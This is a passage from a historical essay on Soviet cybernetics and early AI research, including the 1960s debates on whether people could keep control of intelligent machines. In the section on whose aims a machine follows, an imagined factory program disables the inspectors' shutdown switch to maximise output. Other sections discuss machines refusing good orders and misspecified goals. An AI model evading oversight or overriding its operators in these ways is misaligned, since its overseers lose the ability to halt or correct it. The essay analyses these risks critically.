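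Amosov had explained the advantage of such a network in 1968. All its elements act at the same time, as they do in a brain, while a digital computer must process simultaneous events one after another. He expected a digital computer to take so long over a model with several thousand elements that the results would lose their value. CIA analysts had made a similar point in 1964, when they predicted that analogue equipment would become increasingly important for machines that make decisions. They were wrong in the long run, because digital computers became so fast that researchers now mostly simulate neural networks on them.

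The group tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic, which then housed the department. The researchers gave the robot the coordinates of a destination, and it had to get there without hitting people, trees or benches. It moved purposefully and avoided obstacles. In 1975 the group showed a short film about the robot at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi.

The group concluded that a network built from electronic parts could in principle control a fully autonomous robot. But they also learned from the tests how complicated it is for a machine to deal with natural surroundings, and that its network would have to be trainable. TAIR's links were resistors, so whenever the designers had misjudged a link's strength, somebody had to correct the circuit by hand. Amosov had foreseen this as well, writing in the booklet that it was very hard to make an electronic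 network learn by strengthening its links through use, and harder still to make it form new ones.

TAIR is better evidence that such networks are useful than that Amosov's theory of the mind is correct. Steering round a bench does not require imagining other people's feelings or overcoming instincts, so the tests did not cover the parts of the theory that were most distinctively his.

The department then used Malysh ("Kid"), a robot built in 1979, to investigate networks that could be taught. In *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982) were still working on how to steer a robot among obstacles. From 1984 to 1986 the Ministry of Defence paid for MAVR, a robot for rough ground with its control circuits inside barrel-shaped wheels. By then the Party and the government were calling for research on robots, but Soviet industry could not make effective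 use of such intelligent machines, and the boom faded.

### Smarter than its makers

Amosov thought that people could build a model "smarter" than all its makers put together. Before computers, he wrote, only a genius could combine specialists' partial descriptions of a complex system. Now each specialist could program the part he knew, and the programs could run together. Suppose one specialist models the heart, another the kidneys and a third the blood vessels. The combined model might show that a drug which helps the heart for an hour harms it by the next day through its effect on the kidneys, though none of the three had known this.

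"Smarter" here means only that the makers can learn things from the model that they could not have worked out in their heads. A weather forecasting program is smarter than meteorologists in the same sense. Amosov made a bolder suggestion in a table ranking complex systems, abridged here.

| System | What it consists of | What is new in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Proteins and other complex molecules | Change through mutation |
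| Organism with a cerebral cortex | Cells | Limited self-organisation through learned links |
| Human society | People, models and things | Great self-organisation through creative work |
| Hypothetical system of machines | Artificial elements | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

He added that the last type might never come about. In the table he described its structure as flexible and not limited by anything. Elsewhere in the booklet he wrote that, until recently, the power of the human brain had limited how well humanity could model complex systems. He thought further improvement could make computers almost unlimited in this respect, and that their models might learn and even organise themselves.

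Glushkov thought a machine could never be smarter than society as a whole, because he counted machines as part of society. Amosov put machines in a class of their own, so he could ask whether they might surpass the people who built them. It would still be too strong to call their abilities "unlimited", since any machine has a finite number of parts and a finite supply of energy. Amosov also thought that every model simplifies and distorts what it represents, so he expected machines, like people, to be limited and subjective. He hoped they would at least not get carried away by their own ideas, but he doubted it, because a complex model has to teach itself and may then depart from its original programs.

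## How they answered fears of losing control

A machine that departs from its original programs may also depart from what its makers want. In their 1968 collection, Berg and colleagues noted that some cyberneticists had begun to discuss whether machines might displace people. The collection includes replies by Soviet scientists, a novelist and several foreign guests. Nearly all of them expected people to stay in charge, but for different reasons, some of which undermine each other.

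### Whose aims?

Kol'man and his fellow editors argued that a machine has only the aims its designers put into it. In the foreword, they applied this argument to a list of machines that seem to act on their own, including one that refuses to solve a wrongly formulated problem.

Such a refusal follows the designer's intention, but the designer is often not the person giving the orders. An overloaded lift that doesn't move does what the engineer intended but frustrates the passengers. This is harmless because the rule is simple. A machine that had to judge from a lot of evidence whether an order was mistaken might refuse a good one. The person who gave the order would then lose control, even though every rule in the machine came from a human.

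Kol'man unintentionally supplied a stronger counterexample. He quoted a lecture in which Wiener told the legend of the golem, a clay servant that a rabbi made to chop wood and carry water. The rabbi brought it to life by putting a note with a secret name of God in its mouth. One day he forgot to remove the note before going out, and the golem chopped up his furniture and flooded his rooms. It then threatened the whole region until he destroyed it. In the house, at least, the golem was only doing the two jobs the rabbi had given it, with nobody there to stop it.

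Even when people set its main goal, a machine of the kind Glushkov and Feldbaum described works out its own intermediate goals, which can be ones people would never have chosen.

Suppose a program runs a factory for ten days and has to produce as much as possible. The factory makes 100 tonnes a day. There is a 40 per cent chance that inspectors will halt it after five days, so on average the program can expect

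0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 800 tonnes.

If the program spends the first day disconnecting the inspectors' switch, it loses 100 tonnes but is certain of the other 900. A program that compares plans only by output will therefore disconnect the switch. Nobody gave it a wish to escape inspection, and it doesn't need one. (The factory is imaginary, and a real program could do this only if it knew about the switch and had some way to reach it.)

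Kol'man could answer that people still set the main aim, which was to produce as much as possible. That is true, but people also need to know what the machine will do to achieve it.

Learning raises a further difficulty, because people who teach a machine by example may fail to convey their aim. If engineers show a machine photographs of sound and faulty bearings, and all the faulty ones happen to be on a dark bench, the machine may learn to reject anything on a dark background, which none of the engineers intended. Semkov reports Glushkov's claim that machines can establish facts independently of their creators. If they do, such a mistake will be harder to notice.

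### The loyal dog

Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who headed the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow, wrote an essay for the collection called "Machines of the Future". He agreed that the computers of his day had no will and did only what people ordered. But he thought designers could give a machine a will by writing a goal for its existence into its program, and that machines opposed to people were possible in principle.

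Dorodnitsyn was not afraid of thinking machines, because he thought designers could make obedience part of a machine's nature. He traced people's good and bad qualities alike to the instinct of self-preservation, which natural selection had strengthened over billions of years. Designers could give a machine an equally basic drive to preserve its masters. He pointed out that a dog goes on loving and serving a man who beats it. In Chekhov's story "Kashtanka", a dog leaves a kind master and returns to a worse one because she had become attached to him first. Dorodnitsyn considered attachment an emotion that designers could fully reproduce in a machine.

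Dorodnitsyn's answer is better than Kol'man's because he asked which aims designers should choose. But he also wanted the machine to find its own way of fulfilling its main purpose, so Wiener's warning about badly described purposes still applies. A machine whose only purpose was to preserve its masters might lock them indoors to keep them safe. The American writer Jack Williamson used this idea in his 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots built to guard people from harm forbid them almost everything.

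Kashtanka is also an awkward example because she ran away in the middle of a circus performance from a kind master who had fed and trained her. Loyalty like hers goes to whoever wins it first, whether or not he deserves it. Dorodnitsyn expected the machines' creators to build in the right attachment if they were "normal, human people", so his safeguard depends on what kind of people they are.

The machines' loyalty might not last, either, if they copied themselves with small changes, as Kolmogorov had imagined. A machine that put less effort into serving its masters could make more copies of itself, and its descendants would gradually outnumber the loyal machines. Dogs have remained loyal partly because people decide which of them to breed.

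### Captain Nemo and the collective

Dorodnitsyn also argued that the makers of machines would not let them become dangerous. He wrote that a super-machine would need many people to build it, unlike in novels, where a lone genius like Jules Verne's Captain Nemo creates it. Even as brilliant a designer as Lebedev could do nothing without a large team and the many institutes that developed the physics and technology of computers, and Dorodnitsyn thought it would hardly be possible to lead all these people into collective suicide.

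He admitted that some groups, or even states divided into hostile classes, might want to use machines to harm mankind, but he trusted humanity to curb them. He wrote that people had first used aircraft, rockets and the splitting of the atom for war, and that all three now had peaceful uses.

Dorodnitsyn had a fair point against stories about mad inventors, but a large team gives no protection against a mistake that all its members share. Each member may also do their part correctly without knowing what the whole will do, like the players in Dneprov's stadium. His history was also too hopeful. The first aeroplanes were not weapons, but American aircraft were bombing Vietnam in the year the collection appeared. Nuclear power stations had not replaced nuclear weapons, of which the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands.

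Glushkov's claim that no machine could be smarter than society as a whole does little to answer the fear of losing control either, because it doesn't establish that anyone in that society could check a machine's decisions. According to the CIA, Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential for managing an increasingly complex economic and social system. These machines would handle problems where the data was incomplete, or where it was complete but so extensive that the problem was by definition beyond human decision makers.

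Officials could not check a decision of this second kind by working it out themselves. They could test the machine on past years, compare its results with another machine's, or try its plan in one region first. These checks all take time and require someone with the authority to reject the plan.

Glushkov was more concerned with introducing machines than with restraining them. In his 1962 article he wrote that computers must fully automate the State Bank, the communications services and several other parts of the government apparatus. He expected them to spread further into every sphere of life each year. Kirtchik asks in the subtitle of her study whether a machine that cannot "think" can "control". Berg denied that machines could think but was eager to use them in management, although believing that a machine doesn't understand what it is doing is a reason to supervise it more closely.

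### The golem and capitalism

Kol'man's other answer was that the danger lay in capitalism. He wrote that Wiener had told him, at a congress in Naples, of being tormented by the thought that cybernetics might be used to annihilate humanity. (The American translation dates the conversation to the autumn of 1964, but Wiener had died that March.) Kol'man thought Wiener had failed to understand that the social structure, not cybernetics or science itself, was to blame for turning human discoveries against people.

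In the lecture about the golem, Wiener had also worried that society might fall apart even if the machines never rebelled. Complicated machines break down easily, he reasoned, so the workers who look after them must be much better educated than assembly-line workers, and educated people are less willing to submit to someone else's will. Kol'man replied that this danger, too, came entirely from capitalist exploitation. In a communist society, he argued, a person would consciously accept the discipline of the collective, and its will would become his own.

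Kol'man was right that the owners' purposes matter, since a machine that works perfectly will harm people if its owners want it to. But Wiener had also warned that owners might get something they did not want from a machine, and changing the owner does not fix a badly described goal. The discipline Kol'man described in his reply might even make this problem worse, because workers who have learned to treat the collective's will as their own may be slower to object when a machine carries out that will badly.

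Glushkov argued that only a socialist or communist society could use cybernetic machines properly. Under capitalism, he wrote, production was anarchic and nobody had the means to carry out a machine's optimal plan. If he was right, socialism would increase the benefits of a good plan but also the harm from a bad one, because the government could apply either to the whole economy.

Socialism also did not prevent people from automating nuclear war, Wiener's gravest example. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counterattack if an enemy killed the country's leaders. They left the final decision to officers in a bunker. This was a sensible precaution, but it would have been unnecessary if capitalism had been the only danger.

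Kol'man had a useful idea of what people need to control a large system. In his cybernetic model of a well-run society, no part is idle or overloaded, and feedback corrects deviations as they arise. Information travels equally well from the "brain" to the "peripheral organs" and back, with as little distortion as possible.

Soviet planners struggled to get accurate information from factories. A manager who reported his factory's true capacity could expect a higher target the next year, so he had reason to understate it. Planners could therefore control a computer and still not control the economy. For example, if a factory could make 1,000 tractors but its manager reported 800, a computer using his figure would send too little steel for 1,000, and its calculation would still look correct.

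### The machine as a personality

In "The Machine as a Personality", the science-fiction writer Sever Gansovsky asked whether taking an intelligent robot apart might some day resemble murder. He also asked whether machines might become cleverer than people, replace human civilisation and drive mankind from the Earth. He expected neither, because he thought a machine could not be a personality.

Gansovsky wrote that a person is the result of four biographies. The first is the evolution of his species, which gave him a human body, and the second is his own growth in that body. The third is learning to speak, which brought him into a culture thousands of years old. The fourth is what he has studied and his part in the life of society. The last two matter more and more as civilisation develops.

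Gansovsky applied this account to an imagined machine with *War and Peace* stored in its memory. The machine could instantly supply the words that follow any phrase in the novel, but he denied that it knew the book. Readers care about Natasha Rostova because they have had similar dreams. To someone without such experience, a great line of verse means no more than an equation whose terms are all unknown.

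Next he supposed that the machine joins a group of colleagues and records everything they say. He argued that it would still not share their experience unless it enjoyed fresh air and disliked breathing stale air, and could make friends, have a family, love and hate. That would require a machine that resembled a person in appearance and function. He admitted that someone might use a genetic code to create a biological robot with a stomach that preferred rare beefsteaks, but he said such a robot would be outside the discussion.

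Gansovsky also distinguished two meanings of intelligence. Ashby had defined it as the ability to make a suitable choice from the information received, and by that definition machines already far outperformed people on many narrow problems. Gansovsky meant the ability to connect things like an elementary particle, a stranger's face in the street, Pushkin's poetry and the situation in South-East Asia, and to judge them all by the interests of society. He wrote that the cleverest machine would lose to the humblest human being at this.

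His example shows why a machine that can only recite a novel doesn't understand it. Today's language models can also discuss Natasha's motives, without having lived a life like hers. But a machine doesn't have to be a personality to displace people. The program that disconnects the inspectors' switch has no friends or family, and needs only Ashby's kind of intelligence. If Gansovsky was right that a machine could not judge by the interests of society, people have more reason to worry about one that chooses well in Ashby's sense.

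Gansovsky and Dorodnitsyn cannot both be right. Dorodnitsyn's safeguard requires a machine that is attached to its masters, while Gansovsky thought only a machine very like a human being could love. The safeguard might work if the machine only behaved as if it were attached, but its makers would need to know that it would keep doing so in untested situations.

### Partners

Several contributors expected people and machines to divide the work. Albert Ducrocq, a French writer on cybernetics, thought people would study the world and set problems for machines to solve. He argued that a robot as versatile as a person would cost so much that nobody would think of replacing a person with it. This argument for partnership holds only while such machines remain expensive, and computing has become far cheaper since the 1960s.

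Dorodnitsyn compared computers to turbines. A 500,000-kilowatt turbine replaces the muscle power of five million people, at about 100 watts each, but nobody is afraid of it. He expected computers to amplify people's intellect in the same way. However, when turbines and engines took over heavy work, people could still earn a living by their judgement. A machine that also takes over judgement leaves them with fewer kinds of paid work.

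Lem's essay "Myths of Science" contains a different reply. An atomic scientist can turn mercury into gold, he wrote, but has no reason to. Similarly, people would be able to build an exact copy of a living brain, but nobody would. He thought people who defended man's superiority over machines were wasting their effort, since nobody dreamed of replacing man throughout civilisation.

Lem was probably right about what people wanted, but machines can replace people without anyone wanting that overall. If every office replaces its clerks because a machine is cheaper, clerks will disappear without any general plan. Later in the essay, Lem warned that people might achieve almost any aim and find that what it took to get there had made it absurd.

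The Polish computer scientist Konrad Fiałkowski took the danger more seriously. He expected that building a device as capable as the brain would take hundreds of years rather than tens, but he saw no reason why the brain could not be surpassed. It had evolved for the conditions in which our ancestors lived, when people needed to judge the flight of a stone. He argued that it was a lucky coincidence that the same organ could cope with rockets and theoretical physics, and that it might not cope with future problems. Jet pilots already relied on an autopilot when they could not make decisions fast enough.

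Fiałkowski thought that once machines could improve themselves and formulate problems their designers had not foreseen, living with them would become "problem No. 1" for civilisation. He did not think they would be as easy to control as a car, though he did not expect a war with them either. Before that point, people would have a chance to see that developing the machines further might be unsafe. But he added that they might not want to draw that conclusion, and the decisions would then remain with the machines.

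His own solution was to join humans and machines. He gave the example of a rocket guided by a cat's severed head, which watches the target on a screen and steers the engines through its motor nerves. He did not explain whether anyone had made this work. He argued that people who connected their brains directly to computers could handle vast amounts of data at great speed. In his view, there would be no conflict with automatons, because it would make no sense to ask whether such a being was an automaton or a man.

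The cat is a poor argument for symbiosis, since it has become a component of somebody else's weapon. Connecting a brain to a machine doesn't settle which of them makes the decisions. If the machine prepares a thousand options a second and the brain can examine only one, the machine effectively determines which options the person considers. Fiałkowski accepted that the new humanity would have little in common with us, so the conflict might end because people as we know them no longer existed.

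The philosopher Igor Akchurin discussed a slower way of joining people and machines, by replacing organs with artificial ones. He compared opponents of this to Calvin, who sent the physician Michael Servetus to the stake, and pointed out that even a headache tablet interferes with the brain. But he thought there might be a limit beyond which nobody had the right to intrude, not even humanity as a whole acting with the kindest intentions. He did not say where the limit lay and left it for scientists and philosophers to investigate. Such a limit matters for control because a person with an artificial heart depends on whoever maintains it.

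### Fear and half-knowledge

Kolmogorov traced the fear of machines that imitate people to half-knowledge. Dorodnitsyn was harsher and ended his essay by writing that only people with a low opinion of human intellect and will feared future machines. Kol'man thought that some people could not bear to see automatons intrude on thinking, which they considered the privilege of humans, the "tsar of nature". He thought similar psychological causes led others to exaggerated enthusiasm.

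They were probably right about many newspaper readers. But Kolmogorov was answering people who found it degrading that someone might explain or copy them, which is a different fear from losing control of a machine. A person can welcome an explanation of the mind and still want to know who can switch the machine off. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, worried about losing control more publicly than almost anyone.

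### "The Friend" and Amosov's personality

In his lecture, Kolmogorov described Lem's "The Friend" as an interesting and witty story about a machine that wants to control humanity. He mentioned it while discussing whether people could create new forms of life unlike themselves, and did not discuss the danger of losing control.

In the story, a lonely man named Harden asks a member of a radio club to help him build an apparatus for a friend. The friend turns out to be an electronic brain, which needs people's help and gets it because Harden is devoted to it. The story poses a problem for Dorodnitsyn's argument, which relied on the size of the collective that builds a machine. Once the machine exists, it may need only one or two helpers. The story also reverses his comparison with the dog, because the person has become attached to the machine.

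Amosov came closer than Glushkov to describing an artificial mind with goals of its own. Holland (1969), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 6*, summarised an article by "the leading Soviet researcher on medical cybernetics", who was almost certainly Amosov. The researcher thought people would create artificial intelligence on a large scale in time, but that no automaton would come close to human intelligence, which required a personality with consciousness and imagination. Gansovsky had also tied human intelligence to personality and had concluded that machines would not have it, whereas Amosov wanted to build a machine that did.

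In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) predicted that researchers would soon develop models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence, and that these models would eventually surpass it. He saw this as a reason to do the research, because he expected artificial intelligence to speed up science greatly.

His theory of the mind also suggests how an artificial mind could go wrong. The hungry father shared his one loaf because his child's imagined feelings counted for more than his own pleasure in eating. Suppose an artificial mind has the same structure, is just as intelligent, and understands equally well that the child is hungry, but gives the child's feelings a tenth of the weight. Eating the whole loaf now scores 6 − 0.9 = 5.1 and sharing it scores 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, so the artificial mind eats the whole loaf.

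## Artificial intelligence becomes a Soviet research field, 1970s

Soviet researchers built learning machines as part of cybernetics for years before any of them worked in a field called artificial intelligence, an American term from the 1950s. The CIA surveyed this work under the American name in July 1964 and judged it about as advanced as work in the United States. Soviet researchers had started later but seemed to be progressing faster, which the analysts attributed to official support. Their programs for recognising patterns, learning and searching for solutions compared well with American ones, but neither country had made much progress on machines that could plan. The analysts also regarded the published arguments about minds and machines as rare examples of intellectual freedom in the USSR.

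The analysts relied mainly on published papers, which are a better guide to theory than to equipment. They thought Soviet engineers could probably build whatever the theorists designed. But according to Dmitry Pospelov's history in Pospelov and Fet, the country was six or seven years behind in computer technology by the end of the 1960s, because Western manufacturers had replaced single transistors with integrated circuits. Soviet industry then turned to copying IBM's machines, a decision he called fatal for the country's computer science.

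### Councils and congresses

People who wanted to model intelligence worked at many institutes of control, mathematics, psychology and linguistics. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, gave them a common organisation. In 1973 the Academy set up a council on artificial intelligence within its Committee on Systems Analysis, and a year later it added a section on the subject to the Council on Cybernetics. Kirtchik found in the Academy's archives that Pospelov headed both bodies and that many of the same people belonged to both, including Glushkov and the Novosibirsk computer scientist Andrei Ershov.

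The first Soviet congress on artificial intelligence met in Tbilisi in 1974. In September 1975 the city hosted the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where Amosov's group showed its film of the robot TAIR. About 220 foreign scientists came, more than a hundred of them from the United States. Berg sat on the international committee with the Americans Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of the field.

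The foreign papers, most of them American, tended to describe particular working systems, while the Soviet ones were more theoretical. A Soviet participant reported afterwards that the American work was narrow and had no theoretical justification, "but effective". Soviet researchers' limited access to good computers probably explains part of the difference, since theoretical work could be done without them.

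In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, IBM and Xerox. The group concluded that Soviet theory was as good as American theory, and sometimes better, but that the Americans had more money, better training and better machines. The same year Germogen Pospelov and the British researcher Donald Michie organised an international meeting at Repino, near Leningrad. Cooperation slowed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

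Germogen Pospelov counted 30 to 35 specialists in the USSR who could lead an artificial intelligence project in 1975. In 1986 he estimated that about 250 people worked in the field, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. His two Soviet figures are not comparable, because the first includes only potential leaders. In 1987 the Academy replaced the section with a Council on Artificial Intelligence, separate from cybernetics.

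### Drawing the maze

Dmitry Pospelov (1932–2019), a younger mathematician with the same surname, did the most to develop the field's theory. From 1964 to 1970 he and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin ran a seminar on "psychonics" at the Moscow Energy Institute. Bionics engineers borrowed designs from living organisms, and Pospelov and Pushkin wanted to borrow from the psychology of thinking in the same way.

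Pospelov and Pushkin disagreed with Newell and Simon, whose General Problem Solver was the best-known American model of thought. The user gives the program a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted steps. The program compares its position with the goal, chooses a step that reduces the difference, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Pospelov and Pushkin called this the maze model, because the solver moves through corridors that somebody else has laid out.

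A maze with four ways forward at each of ten junctions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, routes. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, that rejects two of the four ways at each junction leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Heuristics made the General Problem Solver practical. But they can only help if the maze contains a way out, and Pospelov and Pushkin argued that in real problems the solver is not given a complete list of options.

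Pushkin also thought the Americans had done too few experiments and that their recordings of students thinking aloud were not enough. He filmed the eyes of chess players as they looked for a winning combination and found that their gaze kept returning to certain pieces and moving between them. He concluded that a player first builds a model of the position by working out how the important pieces affect one another, instead of testing one move after another.

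The films are weaker evidence than Pushkin supposed, because a player who is considering whether a rook can take a bishop will also look from the rook to the bishop. In 1969 Simon and Michael Barenfeld wrote a program that imitated similar eye movements, which other Soviet psychologists had recorded. The program shifted its attention between pieces that attacked or defended each other, and did not search for a move at all. This supports Pushkin's view that players study the relations between pieces before they search, but it also shows that Simon could account for the finding.

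In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Pospelov proposed a machine called the giromat, a name from a novel by Lem. The giromat would store a model of its surroundings and use it to construct the maze that led to the goal.

A puzzle that McCarthy set for computer programs in 1964 illustrates their goal. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program that tries to place the dominoes one by one has to search an enormous maze of possible placements. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. Including colour in the description of the problem removes almost all of the search.

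McCarthy's puzzle also suggests that the Americans were less attached to ready-made mazes than their Soviet critics implied. Newell and Simon could reply that looking for a good description is itself a search through a maze of descriptions. That reply is fair but of little practical use until someone can say which descriptions to try. Pushkin himself thought that existing logical schemes, including Pospelov's, did not yet fully capture how the mind works.

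### Managing a seaport

Dmitry Pospelov wanted to use these ideas to run systems such as ports, cities and large companies. He thought ordinary automatic control could not run them, for three reasons. Each system is unique, so a controller cannot learn its behaviour by studying identical copies. Nobody can reduce its purpose to one quantity for a computer to maximise. And some of its parts are people, who make their own decisions.

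He had also learned from the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied how very simple devices could adapt without central direction. One such device, given no information about which of two actions is better, repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. If action A fails 20 per cent of the time and action B 60 per cent, the device chooses A in 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 75 per cent, of cases in the long run. It then fails 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a device that chooses at random.

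Tsetlin and his colleagues believed that groups of such devices could coordinate better through local contact than under detailed central orders. At winter schools in Komarovo, near Leningrad, researchers from several disciplines came to agree that nobody could describe a large system completely enough to control it from the centre. Kirtchik points out that applying this conclusion to organisations would contradict the official ideal of the Soviet state. Glushkov's OGAS depended on gathering information from the whole country.

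Pospelov's own method, situational management, uses descriptions close to ordinary language. In an invented example, a port has two berths. Berth 1 is free and has a heavy crane, while berth 2 will be busy for another ten hours. A waiting fruit ship could use either berth and would take six hours to unload. A second ship, carrying a turbine that only the heavy crane can lift, will arrive in four hours.

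The program begins with a description of the port, for example that a ship with perishable cargo is waiting and a suitable berth is free, but another ship will soon need it. It then looks for classes of situation in which experienced dispatchers give the same order. This saves a great deal of work, because a port described by 20 yes-or-no statements can be in 2²⁰, or more than a million, situations, while its dispatchers may have only a few dozen standard orders.

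Two classes fit this situation. One calls for bringing in perishable cargo whenever a suitable berth is free, and the other for keeping the heavy crane free for a ship that needs it soon. The program therefore estimates the result of each order. Bringing in the fruit ship now would delay the turbine ship by two hours, while keeping berth 1 empty for the turbine ship would make the fruit ship wait ten hours for berth 2. The program brings in the fruit ship, provided someone has specified that a ten-hour delay to fruit is worse than a two-hour delay to a turbine.

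Judgements like this have to come from the dispatchers, so the program reflects both their experience and their bad habits. An unprecedented event, such as a strike, may not fit any class. But the program's reasons are in words that a dispatcher can check, which is an advantage over a long list of equations.

Pospelov also had to deal with vague words like "soon" and "near". He developed what he called pseudo-physical logics, in which distance, for example, takes values such as "very close", "quite far" and "neither far nor close". If a crane is very close to a shed and the shed is very close to a gate, the program can conclude that the crane is probably close to the gate. But twenty gaps of 50 metres add up to a kilometre, so the program must weaken its conclusion as the chain of objects gets longer.

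Between 1967 and 1977 supporters of situational management held about twenty conferences and schools, which several hundred specialists attended. Pospelov wrote that the method solved a number of practical problems and anticipated expert systems. These are programs that apply rules obtained from human experts, and he dated them to the mid-1970s. The method did resemble expert systems, but his claim to priority is too strong, because researchers at Stanford had begun work in 1965 on DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to identify molecules. Kirtchik finds that Soviet researchers tried out their ideas in industry, management and medical diagnosis, but that their work remained more speculative than the Americans'.

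### Outside the label

The councils under Germogen Pospelov left out some of the best Soviet work on learning. At the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis were studying when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. Neither belonged to the councils' circle or took part in the international artificial intelligence congresses that the Soviet Union hosted in the 1970s. Officially, research like theirs came under "adaptive systems" or "bionics".

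A simple case shows what they were trying to calculate. Suppose a machine has 1,000 possible rules for telling sound bearings from faulty ones, and must avoid choosing any rule that is wrong 10 per cent of the time or more. The chance that one such rule classifies 100 random examples correctly is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Even if all 1,000 rules are bad, the chance that any of them gets all 100 right is below 2.7 per cent. With a million possible rules, 165 examples give nearly the same protection. The machine can consider a thousand times as many rules with only 65 more examples, provided that future bearings come from the same source.

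This sum does not work for an infinite set of rules, such as all the straight lines that might separate two kinds of point on a sheet of paper. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the problem by counting how many ways the rules can divide the examples. Straight lines can divide three points in all eight possible ways, unless the points lie on a line, but they cannot divide four points in all sixteen. When the number of divisions grows slowly enough as examples are added, a machine can learn reliably from a finite number of them.

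The councils' leaders also said that chess programs and programs that composed music belonged to operations research, the mathematics of finding good plans. The chess program Kaissa, which Mikhail Donskoy's group developed at the institute where Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked, won the world computer championship in 1974. The leaders' definition of artificial intelligence excluded it because it was not designed to reproduce how a chess player thinks.

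Kaissa searched through possible moves and saved time by abandoning bad ones early. Suppose it has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent could answer a second move by winning Kaissa's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other answers. With about 35 moves available at each turn, there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, ways to play the next four turns. A program that always tries the best moves first needs to examine only about 2,450 of them.

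A program needs some chess knowledge to estimate which moves are best. Dmitry Pospelov later wrote that Kaissa owed its success to efficient searching and to heuristics borrowed from chess players. By this account, Kaissa contained some human knowledge and differed less clearly from "real" artificial intelligence than the councils' leaders maintained.

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, wanted a chess program that chose its moves the way a master does. He described a master's thinking as a control system with three levels, which dealt with the route of one piece to its target, the pieces that could help or hinder it, and the position as a whole. His group worked on the program, Pioneer, for decades with government support, but never made it competitive. In 1979 he proposed using its method to plan repairs at power stations, and he later proposed using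 it to plan the national economy 15 or 25 years ahead.

Kaissa's approach was better for winning games, as Deep Blue later confirmed, but it explained little about how masters choose moves, since they do not examine thousands of positions each time. The councils' definition therefore suited people who wanted to understand thinking. It was a poor guide to which methods would succeed, because most of today's artificial intelligence, including language models, depends on statistical learning from examples.

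### "No intellect of its own"

In 1986, while asking the Academy for the new council, Germogen Pospelov told its members that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* records that he regarded the term as a metaphor. In a 1985 book, he had argued that people put their knowledge into a computer, which produces results like those of creative work but has no intellect of its own. He described a chess tournament with a computer as a tournament between programmers.

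Lyapunov had taken much the same position in 1954, and Berg had defended it as head of the Council on Cybernetics. The position also fitted Soviet psychology, where Lev Vygotsky's dominant theory treated a child's mental development as a social activity. In 1977 the literary scholar Yury Lotman argued that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from the collective consciousness that is culture rather than a single mind. Dmitry Pospelov agreed that a machine would need culture. He borrowed from Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales to describe typical characters and courses of events.

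The two Pospelovs took slightly different positions. In a 1976 newspaper interview, Dmitry said that no existing program could yet imitate human intelligence, which he thought could not be reduced to logic or calculation. His statement allowed that a better program might succeed, whereas Germogen's "will not exist" ruled that out. Germogen's wording must have reassured academicians who disliked the name of the council he was asking for.

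His explanation suits situational management well. Every rule in the port program comes from a dispatcher, so any skill the program shows is largely the dispatchers'. The explanation suits a machine that learns from examples less well, since programs can establish facts their programmers did not know, as Glushkov had argued in 1962. The field's leaders had excluded statistical learning, and with it the machines that were hardest to describe as stores of human knowledge.

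### Two explanations

Historians have tried to explain why Soviet specialists concentrated on controlling large systems while Americans concentrated on individual reasoning. Gerovitch's explanation is cultural. According to summaries of his work on the page *history of cybernetics*, he argues that both groups wanted universal laws of thought but generalised from the kinds of organisation and decision-making they saw around them. As Kirtchik describes Gerovitch's 2011 chapter, Americans associated freedom with choice and so modelled thinking as choosing, whereas Russian culture valued creativity and had little respect for freedom of choice.

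Kirtchik objects that Soviet authors contrasted creativity with mechanical work rather than with choice. She attributes the difference partly to Marxism, both official and unorthodox. She also stresses the strength of Soviet control theory and the failings of a centrally managed economy, which drew researchers' attention to large systems.

Her account of the institutions is more convincing. A general who specialised in automatic control led the councils, and Pushkin had studied railway dispatchers, so the field's interest in traffic is not surprising. National culture cannot easily explain why Donskoy and Botvinnik built such different chess programs in the same city, or why McCarthy also saw the limits of plain search. Marxism has a similar weakness as an explanation, since Kolmogorov worked under the same official philosophy and reached the opposite conclusion about thinking machines.

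Gerovitch and Kirtchik may disagree less than Kirtchik suggests. The planned economy is one of the patterns of organisation Gerovitch had in mind, and a planner who must draw up the options before choosing among them has a practical reason to find the maze model inadequate. Gerovitch also writes that Soviet and Western cyberneticists used much the same mathematical models and differed mainly in the political and cultural meaning they gave to those models.

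In a French conference abstract, Kirtchik (2025) restates her view that Soviet specialists wanted to give managers a new language for their problems. She writes that Dmitry Pospelov envisioned an intelligent machine that would eventually take control where complexity overwhelmed people.
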